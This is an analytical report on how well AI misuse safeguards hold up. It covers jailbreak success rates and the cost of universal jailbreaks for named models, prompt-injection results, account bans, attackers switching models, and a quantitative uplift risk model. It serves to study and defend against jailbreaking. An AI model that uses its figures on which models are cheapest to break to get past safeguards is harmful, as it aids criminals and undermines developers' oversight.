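AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes one layered defence, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for an earlier prototype in thousands of hours of human attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version for a week. After five days, four participants had got past all eight of its levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

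A safeguard that withstands attacks in a contest may still fail against another attacker. In a 2024 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, only two of 25 models withstood the attacks. Both used circuit breakers, a method that interrupts a model as it starts to produce something harmful. A year later, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded every time against the published version of that method. The two contest models, which were Gray Swan's own, also had other defences, so they might have done better against this attacker.

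OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a comparison between models depends on which model the attacks targeted. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of prompts, written by attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI acknowledges that the test's design partly explains Sol's low score. Prompts tuned against Astra would probably lower its score too. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist the attackers it was trained against, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

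OpenAI also used attackers that read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several turns. With a budget of ten attempts, a model passes this test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the public product.

One part of the automated red-teaming of the complete system used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the computing the attackers used. It uncovered new jailbreaks that helped develop software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own attackers may have succeeded because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

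Large-scale academic-style testing produced similar results for Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but the overall figures understated their remaining weaknesses.

### What an adaptive evaluation should specify

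A statement that "experts broke the model" or "experts failed to break it" means little without the conditions of the test. An evaluator could set them out like this before starting:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Attackers get the usage policy and a description of each safeguard, but not the classifiers' weights |
| Budget | 40 expert hours and $5,000 of computing per team |
| Tries | No limit, but the evaluator records every request and every ban that would have followed |
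| Feedback | Attackers see whether a safeguard blocked the request, and which one |
| Stopping rule | A team stops when one method works on 8 of 10 unseen requests, or when its budget runs out |
| Patching | The developer may fix weaknesses after each round, and attackers then get a new budget |

Attackers can succeed considerably more often when they know how a safeguard works. One of the secret-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested let through 76% of attacks when the attack search had no information about the defence and 95% when it had the full design. Developers usually give their testers more information than an outsider would have. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some mitigations so that the testers could examine the others separately.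 Testers find weaknesses faster with this help, so the hours they take underestimate how long an outsider without it would need.

Evaluators need to define a successful attack just as carefully. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. If both sides had agreed on a set of requests and a standard for the answers, they could have settled the dispute with a test. Automated graders can also cause errors because attackers can fool them too. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

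The stopping rule matters most when some teams fail. Suppose ten teams get 40 hours each. Four find a universal jailbreak, after 5, 9, 20 and 30 hours, and six find nothing. The successful teams take 16 hours on average, but a developer who reports only that figure leaves out the six teams that were still trying at 40 hours. A better report gives the share of teams that had succeeded by each point: 20% by 10 hours, 30% by 20 hours and 40% by 40 hours.

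Such a curve also shows when one safeguard is better against casual attackers and another against professionals. Here are two invented safeguards:

| Effort per attacker | Attackers who beat safeguard A | Attackers who beat safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 1% |
| 10 hours | 15% | 10% |
| 100 hours | 20% | 80% |

Safeguard B does better in a one-hour test, but safeguard A does better in a hundred-hour test. If nearly all attackers give up within an hour, B prevents more misuse. If the developer mainly fears a few state-backed teams, it should choose A. To estimate expected harm from these results, the developer must also estimate how much effort attackers will make.

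### Repeated tries and account bans

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If a safeguard blocks 99% of tries and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Suppose instead that each attacker repeats one request, and that one request in five has a 5% chance of getting through on each try while the rest never do. The average chance per try is still 1%, but after 100 tries only about 20% of attackers will have succeeded.

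Real tries can be even further from independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Within 200 tries, the attack succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards and never in a restricted coding environment. Evaluators therefore have to measure how the success rate rises with repeated tries, because they can't calculate it from the first try.

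Bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If a developer closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 3% chance on that account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 26%. The attacker would need 34 accounts to match the 63% chance that 100 tries give without bans.

Monitoring systems also miss some attempts at misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it responds. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

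Suppose a developer used such a system to ban people automatically at the first flag, and it caught 78% of an attacker's failed attempts. The attacker would have about a 1.3% chance of success per account, and would need about 78 accounts for a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same arithmetic applies to innocent people. If false positives were independent, someone with 100 harmless conversations would have a 63% chance of being banned.

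Waiting for three flags gives the attacker a 3.8% chance per account and reduces the innocent user's risk to about 8%. That risk is still far too high for a product with millions of users, which is one reason to have people review the cases. The risk would be higher for security researchers, whom filters flag more often, and lower for most other users.

AI Frontiers points out that attackers can develop methods on open models, where nobody can detect or ban them, and then try the best ones on a protected model. The protected model's developer would see only the last few tries, so an evaluation that assumes every try risks a ban would overestimate how well bans work.

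### Experts, ordinary criminals and shared methods

A common objection to worst-case testing is that most criminals aren't experts and don't have 500 helpers, knowledge of the safeguards or 200,000 hours of computing. Many will reword a request a few times and then give up. A developer that treats every successful red-team attack as a sign that its safeguard is worthless may drop a useful safeguard or make it so strict that legitimate users leave.

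The usual reply is that only one person has to be an expert, because others can copy the jailbreak. Imagine 1,000 criminals who are each willing to spend an hour on a jailbreak that takes an expert 7 hours to invent. Working alone, few or none will find it. If the expert posts it online and others can apply it in 10 minutes, all 1,000 can use it. People shared early ChatGPT jailbreaks widely, and the 10-minute result from the UK AI Security Institute came from a public method.

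Anthropic accounts for both arguments in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale scores how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone who has the method can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get the method. A public method gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

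Rating a jailbreak partly on discoverability is a sensible way to combine an expert's result with a novice's chances, but discoverability can change overnight. A jailbreak that scores zero for it today would get the top score if someone leaked the method tomorrow. A criminal group that spent months finding a jailbreak may also keep using it in secret while its discoverability score is still zero. Anthropic lets its staff raise the calculated rating but not lower it, and raising it could cover such cases.

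The objection still partly holds after a jailbreak becomes public. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model that complies may not give an accurate answer that a novice can use. But ordinary criminals are also becoming harder to distinguish from experts. Zhang and colleagues cite a September 2026 Anthropic report that criminal groups and hacktivists now run AI-driven campaigns like those suspected state-sponsored attackers ran a year earlier. Worst-case tests are best for finding what could go wrong if a method spreads, but to estimate how often it will go wrong, a developer also needs to test novices with and without the expert's method.

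### The race to patch

A public jailbreak is useful only until the developer blocks it, so attackers have a reason to keep good methods secret and developers have a reason to pay for reports of them. Anthropic runs a programme where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Blocking a reported attack is easier than stopping new variants of it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers a single known attack, before attackers have adapted to the classifier. OpenAI patched many early ChatGPT jailbreaks, but new variants kept appearing. For Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new ones. To find out whether a patch has helped, evaluators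 should give attackers time to adapt to it and then compare the new effort curve with the old one.

The speed of patching can matter as much as the strength of the safeguard. If an attacker uses each jailbreak until the developer blocks it and then looks for another, the share of time with a working jailbreak is

time to patch / (time to patch + time to find)

If an attacker takes 7 hours to find a jailbreak and the developer takes 48 hours to patch it, the attacker has access 87% of the time. Making jailbreaks take ten times as long to find lowers that share to 41%, while cutting the patching time to one hour instead lowers it to 12.5%. An attacker who saves up several jailbreaks can keep access for more of the time, because the next one is ready as soon as the developer blocks the one in use.

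The time to patch a jailbreak runs from an attacker's first use of it, so it includes the time the developer takes to notice. A developer that fixes reported jailbreaks within an hour may still leave an unreported one open for months. If a model's weights are downloadable, a patch doesn't change the copies people already have, so a single jailbreak can keep working on them indefinitely.

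## Attackers who switch models or give up

Patches and bans protect only the model they apply to. A ransomware gang that can't get past one developer's filter may try another developer's model. The gang may also go back to ordinary hacking tools, pick a victim with older software, trick an employee into revealing a password, or wait for the next jailbreak. These responses are called displacement, because the gang is still trying to extort someone, while deterrence means the safeguard makes the gang give up.

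### How much harm a block prevents

Three quantities determine what a safeguard achieves once attackers can leave:

- e is the share of harm that the safeguard blocks on its own model.
- d is the share of the blocked harm that attackers try to cause some other way.
- s is how often the moved attempts succeed, relative to how often they would have succeeded on the original model without the safeguard. (In the earlier break-even calculation, s stood for the share of attackers who switch. That share is now d.)

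The moved attempts bring back e × d × s of the harm, so the net cut is

e − eds = e(1 − ds)

Suppose that attackers would do 100 units of harm without the safeguard, and that the safeguard blocks 90 of them (e = 0.9). Attackers attempt 54 of those 90 units elsewhere (d = 0.6) and succeed half as often (s = 0.5), which brings back 27. The net reduction in harm is 63%, and the offset, ds, is 30% of the harm blocked.

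Raising e from 90% to 99% would increase the net cut to only about 69%. If e stayed at 90% but other developers improved their safeguards enough to lower s from 0.5 to 0.2, the net cut would be about 79%. A developer may therefore prevent more harm by helping a careless rival improve its safeguards than by perfecting its own filter.

Since d can't exceed 1, displacement makes things worse overall only if the moved attempts do more harm than the original ones would have. They might, because someone who moves to a downloaded model no longer risks a ban or a report to the police, and may keep going for longer.

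The parameter d is a share of harm rather than of people, and the two shares can differ widely. For example, a filter might block 90 amateurs who would each do 1 unit of harm and 10 professionals who would each do 10. If the amateurs give up and the professionals switch to another model, only 10% of the attackers have moved, but they account for 53% of the harm.

### What it costs to break four models

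The best public evidence on how easily attackers could succeed by switching models comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In the summer of 2026, it ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways, 1,000 of them random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

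They first tried each combination on 8 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those too, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak. To count as a success, an answer had to comply, address what the attacker wanted, and contain enough of the harmful details on a checklist.

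| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks from the expert's choices | Average cost of one, by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to find it and make sure it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Those ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak exists, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it this way would cost more than that.

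FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates Grok's vulnerability. It says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the jailbreaks the expert chose.

The prices cover only what the models' developers charge for use, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The ranking held in every variation of the cost calculation that the researchers tried. They left out adaptive attacks, which can do better against the strongest models, so a model may be unsafe even if they found no jailbreak. They also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone do damage. In a check against human judgement, the automatic graders missed about 24% of the real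 jailbreaks, so the true counts may be higher.

### When the weakest model sets the price

Suppose a criminal wants help with a cyberattack and any of the four models would do. The cheapest to break is Grok, at $206. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, the lowest price would still be $206. If Grok's developer fixed Grok, the lowest price would rise to Gemini's $581, and it would pass $14,000 only after Google fixed Gemini as well. Until both are fixed, hardening Fable 5 does nothing to stop this criminal.

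In biology, the lowest price is already above $14,000, at least for this kind of attack on these four models. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that developers started with biology, that their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get right. If that explains the higher price, the other domains could catch up.

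FAR.AI concludes that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest model. It also thinks that attackers will probably try several other models if one refuses them. The leaderboard measures how easily attackers would succeed if they switched models (s), but not how many of them switch (d), so it doesn't test this second claim.

An attacker who needs the most capable model can't just switch to the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. Suppose a criminal project succeeds 20% of the time with a weak model that costs $100 to jailbreak, and 60% of the time with a strong one that costs $14,000. The strong model costs $13,900 more and raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so it is worth using if success would bring in more than about $35,000. If its developer raises the cost of a jailbreak to $140,000, that threshold rises to about $350,000. Attackers who expect to make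 an amount between the two thresholds now use the weak model and succeed a third as often. The safeguard prevents harm even though the weak model still costs only $100 to jailbreak. It doesn't stop a gang that expects a $1 million ransom or affect a petty thief who would have used the weak model anyway.

The leaderboard covers only closed models. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, whereas a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), which FAR.AI published in November 2026, reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and with up to 99.4% of requests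 after a simple bypass.

### Opioids, hijackings and burglaries

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI misuse moves elsewhere when a safeguard blocks it. Economists and criminologists have measured displacement after other kinds of safeguards, and found anything from no displacement to enough to cancel the safeguard's benefit.

In August 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced the pills with a version that was harder to abuse. Many users switched to heroin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising that month and that heroin deaths began climbing the next. Total deaths from heroin and opioids did not fall, because a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula,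 2018) compared states and found that heroin deaths rose most where people had misused OxyContin most before the change. It attributes the heroin epidemic of those years largely to the new pill.

If s measures deaths, ds was about 1 in this case, an offset of 100%. This doesn't require every user to have switched, because deaths would also have stayed level if half of them had switched and heroin had been twice as deadly for them.

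People with an addiction can't easily stop, so they are a better model for a gang that lives off ransoms than for a bored teenager who wants to try some malware. The availability of a substitute also mattered. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths grew more where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before 2010. The long-run effect may be better than the early one. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might reduce the number of people who start misusing opioids. A study of the first few years would count the people who switched but miss most of those who never started.

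Terrorists have switched methods in a similar way. US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993) found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* that hijackings fell afterward, but assassinations increased, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on embassies fell and assassinations of officials outside them rose. Enders and Sandler warned that the unintended effects of such a policy could do more damage than it prevented. Incident counts alone can't show whether that happened, because hijacking an airliner endangers many more people than kidnapping a diplomat. An AI developer would have the same difficulty comparing harms if it blocked help with malware and criminals turned to fraud.

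The evidence on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better street lighting or locks. Crime moved elsewhere or changed form in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists often attribute to offenders not knowing exactly where the extra protection ends. Thirteen of the studies allowed an estimate of the overall effect after accounting for movement to nearby areas. When crime did move, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

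The value of d is probably higher for AI misuse than for burglary, because someone with a blocked request can paste it into another chatbot in seconds, while a burglar who moves has to learn a new neighbourhood. But switching only helps if the other model will answer the request well. So d may be closer to the opioid case for misuse that many models can handle, and closer to the burglary case for misuse that needs an ability few models have.

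### Signs of switching in threat reports

AI companies' reports on malicious users they have caught show that some use several models. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes phishing operators with apparent links to China who used ChatGPT and looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek. A month later, Google's threat intelligence team reported that APT28, a Russian military hacking group, had used malware that gets its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model, through a hosting service.

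A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report is closer to displacement. A user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Other groups keep trying the models that refuse them. The Cognitive Revolution mentions Cambridge research on Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group that has used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives and has trained its cells in jailbreaking. Some people also keep using a model after its developer excludes them. Anthropic blocks accounts from China, but Gleave says that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers offer a cheap way around the block. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit,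 which would make each new account more expensive without requiring proof of identity.

Threat reports are good evidence that attackers switch models and of how they do it. We can't estimate d from them, because a developer's records don't show where a banned attacker goes. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had banned a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. After the ban, Anthropic could no longer see what the group did.

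Suppose a developer bans 200 people and other companies later recognise 20 of them. The share who moved could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, because the other 180 may have given up, downloaded a model, opened new accounts or gone to a competitor that didn't notice them. Companies also choose which cases to publish and miss some misuse, and people who never tried because they expected a ban don't appear in any report. Attackers who use two models haven't necessarily been displaced from one to the other, since the phishing operators, for example, may have been interested in DeepSeek because it was cheap.

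### Do open-weight models make safeguards pointless?

Filters and bans don't affect an attacker who runs a downloaded model. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Some people conclude that safeguards on closed models only inconvenience honest customers.

Switching cancels out a safeguard's benefit only if d, the share of blocked harm that moves to other models, and s, the success rate of moved attempts relative to the original ones, are both close to 1. If a safeguard blocks 95% of harm, 80% of the blocked harm moves, and the moved attempts succeed 90% as often, the safeguard still cuts total harm by about 27%. That is far below 95% but may well be worth having if the harm is serious.

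The main reason to expect a lower s is that open models have been less capable at the most dangerous tasks. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated attack on a company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the US models best at hacking reached step 28.5. Safeguards don't explain the gap, since The Decoder reports that K3 did not refuse to help with exploits and offensive operations. An attacker who gets only halfway through an attack may steal nothing, so s could be far below 17/28.5, or 60%, against a target like this one. Against a small business with old software, both models might succeed, and s would be close to 1.

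The gap in general ability between open and closed models has narrowed quickly. In mid-October 2026, the top eight models on a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed, and open models were a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Less than two weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

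K3.1 Pro may be worse at hacking than its high general score suggests. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training and said it did not want to release weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. A jailbreak can't bring out an ability that the model never learned, though further training might add some of it. If Moonshot's filtering works, it makes other companies' safeguards more valuable, because attackers who leave those companies' models have a worse alternative.

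Even a gap of a few months can help if defenders use the time. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers think companies may keep an advantage by using closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers with open models can exploit them. The advantage depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Gleave points out that some hospitals take more than a year, so a six-month delay would do little for them. He is also less hopeful about biology, because nobody can patch the human body against a virus the way they patch software. In biology, a delay mostly gives people time to take other precautions.

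Running a leading open model privately is also difficult. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent the hardware or use a hosting service, which can keep records and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can.

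A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have the US ban open-weight models that fail safety tests. The ban would apply to download sites and to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supporters expect the banned models to become as unattractive to ordinary users as other things sold on the dark web. They admit that US law can't easily reach hosts abroad and that the proposal would need cooperation from China. Even with that cooperation, a state-backed group could keep a copy and run it on its own computers. The ban would mostly deter people with less money, skill or determination, so the harm it prevented would depend on how much of the total those people cause.

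## Estimating risk when attempts and effort respond

Suppose a red team needs eight weeks to get past a safeguard. Whether that is long enough depends on how much time attackers are willing to spend and what they could have done without AI. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an "uplift model", which turns red-team results into an estimate of yearly harm. Uplift is the increase in expected harm that access to an AI system causes, measured here against a world without the assistant.

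### From weeks of delay to expected harm

The model covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker spends on an attempt, and f(t) describes how that time varies between attackers.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t.

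Yearly risk is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R with a different success curve for each situation: p_none for no assistant, p_pre for the unprotected assistant and p_post for the protected one. Experts on the threat estimate the first two, partly from tests of what the model can do. The third comes from the red team's effort curves, through the equation

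p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the assistant has answered for the attacker, and Q is the number an attacker makes per week with the unprotected assistant, so r/Q is how many weeks those requests would take without safeguards. E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. The equation assumes that r answers are equally useful whichever assistant gave them, and that safeguards only add time. If 40 answers take four weeks without safeguards and evasion adds eight, an attacker has the same chance of success after twelve weeks with the protected assistant as after four weeks with the unprotected one.

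The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant, p_none. Clymer and colleagues' formula instead subtracts p_pre, the risk with the unprotected assistant, which doesn't match their definitions. With p_pre, the uplift could never be positive, because safeguards don't make an assistant more useful to attackers.

In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt some crime, and the safeguard costs each of them eight weeks.

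| Time available | Attempts | Success with no AI | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 10 | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Expected successes | | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Getting past the safeguard takes 8 weeks, so attackers with 4 weeks run out of time, those with 12 have 4 left for the crime, and those with 40 have 32. The uplift is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 successes a year. The ten most patient attackers account for three quarters of the remaining successes.

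The average delay isn't enough to calculate the uplift. Suppose half the attackers get past the safeguard immediately and the other half need 16 weeks, so the average is still eight. If 24 weeks of unprotected use give an 8% chance of success, the expected total is 1.95 successes instead of 1.2, and the uplift is 1.25. The total rises because the attackers who get through immediately gain more than the delayed attackers lose, since most of the delayed attackers had little chance of success anyway. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a random variable, so a developer who uses their model needs the full distribution of red-team times.

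### Where the model freezes behaviour

The model keeps the number of attempts per year fixed. If the developer opens the assistant to the public and attempts rise to 150 in the same proportions, successes rise to 1.8 and the uplift rises to 1.1, more than double the original estimate.

Choosing a cautiously high number of attempts doesn't fully correct this, because that number multiplies both the risk with the assistant and the risk without it. Entering 150 instead of 100 also raises the baseline, from 0.7 to 1.05, and gives an uplift of only 0.75. To get the correct 1.1, the developer would have to enter 220 attempts. A better method uses one number of attempts for the world with the assistant and another for the world without it.

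The model also assumes that attackers make a fixed set of requests in a fixed order, but a real attacker could ask the assistant only for what the safeguards let through and look up the rest elsewhere. The evaluation partly allows for this by letting red-teamers start with whichever requests are easiest. The model further assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so it leaves out plans that do more damage because AI improved them.

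### Three months to respond

A shared jailbreak can remove the delay for everyone. With 100 attempts, the number of successes returns to 3.1 and the uplift rises from 0.5 to 2.4. The increase would take a while, because people still need time to carry out the crime.

Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure. In each run, novices start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the assistant behave as though it had no safeguards. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace. Averaged over many runs, the risk climbs and then levels off. With the example inputs, it crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. They conclude that the developer can take one month to respond, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

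The month is a placeholder, and they warn that it would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. The three months also depend on the simulation's assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. A famous jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If risk rises linearly and these newcomers triple its rate, it reaches the threshold in one month, just as the developer finishes its response. Even without them, the developer has no margin if it takes two months to notice the jailbreak.

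### Building a safety case on the estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous from cases that rest on its safeguards. A developer can use an inability case only until the model acquires the dangerous capability.

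Clymer and colleagues outline a case based on safeguards, whose main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise some class of risk above a threshold. To support this, the developer argues that the assistant could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm, that safeguards and response plans keep the risk from that route low enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place. The effort curves, the uplift model and the simulation support the argument about safeguards and response plans. The claim that only one route is dangerous rests on expert judgement, and attackers' reactions could undermine it. A novice who can't get help with the tested route may ask about another that the experts considered too difficult to bother with.

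The case also depends on many smaller claims all being true. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in each supporting claim. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Real claims are seldom independent, so this figure is unreliable.

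Measures other than safeguards can also keep risk low. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, such measures reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does if it succeeds, including when the attacker doesn't use AI.

### Making attempts a result of the model

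Long before chatbots, security analysts had trouble with risk models that assumed attackers would not adapt. The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. A review committee found that its models failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

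Adversarial risk analysis is one way to estimate risk when attackers respond to defences. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that when an adversary can see what the defender does, the probability of an attack has to depend on the defender's choice. The analyst assigns probabilities to what attackers want and believe, then works out how they would respond to each possible defence. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) notes that, unlike standard game theory, the method finds the best decision for only one side, usually the defender. This suits an AI developer, which has to choose safeguards without knowing exactly what attackers want.

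In a simple version of the invented example, 100 people will attempt the crime whatever their chances, and others will try only if their chance of success is high enough. The average chance is 0.7% without AI, and 100 more people try for each percentage point that a public release adds to it. With the protected assistant, the average chance is 1.2%, so 50 more people try and there are 150 attempts.

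More attempts also mean more people looking for jailbreaks, and some will share what they find. Suppose that for every 100 attempts a year, 10% of attackers get hold of a shared jailbreak that removes the delay. If 150 people try, 15% have the jailbreak, which raises the average chance of success to about 1.49%. That attracts more people, for a total of about 179 attempts, and the jailbreak spreads further. The changes get smaller each time. If A is the number of attempts, the two responses together give

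A = 150 + 0.19A

so A is about 185. The average chance of success is then 1.55%, which gives 2.9 successes and an uplift of 2.2. This is the consistent outcome: 185 attempts produce the success rate that attracts 185 attempts. The uplift is more than four times the original 0.5, although the safeguard works exactly as it did in the test.

Attackers can also use other tools instead of the assistant, so the developer should assume that each group of attackers has the best chance of success it could get from any tool. Otherwise, the uplift model can suggest that an assistant with strong safeguards prevents crime. For example, if evasion took 30 weeks, only the attackers with 40 weeks would have any time left, and their chance of success would be about 4%. The model would then predict 0.4 successes, fewer than the 0.7 with no AI, even though these attackers could ignore the assistant and keep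 their 7% chance.

Suppose a rival model already gives the three groups success rates of 0.5%, 2% and 8%, which means 1.7 successes from 100 attempts. After the protected assistant is released, only the attackers with 40 weeks prefer it, because it gives them a 9% success rate. If nothing else changes, the release adds 0.1 successes. If attempts and shared jailbreaks respond as before, and newcomers compare their chances with those the rival gave, there are about 126 attempts and 2.5 successes, an uplift of 0.8 successes over the rival.

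The developer can also respond to a better safeguard by admitting more users. Suppose it accepts an uplift of at most 1.5. With no rival model, a fully public release would exceed that limit, with an uplift of 2.2, but the developer could stay within it by vetting users to keep out 38% of the newcomers. If it later improved the safeguard, it could relax the vetting until the uplift was 1.5 again. A developer that always expands up to its limit cancels all the benefit of a better safeguard, unless it has already admitted everyone.

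### Which input reverses the decision

The 2.2 depends on two invented inputs that nobody has measured. The next table shows the uplift for other values, with no rival model.

| Attackers with a shared jailbreak, per 100 attempts | 20 newcomers per percentage point | 100 newcomers per percentage point | 200 newcomers per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
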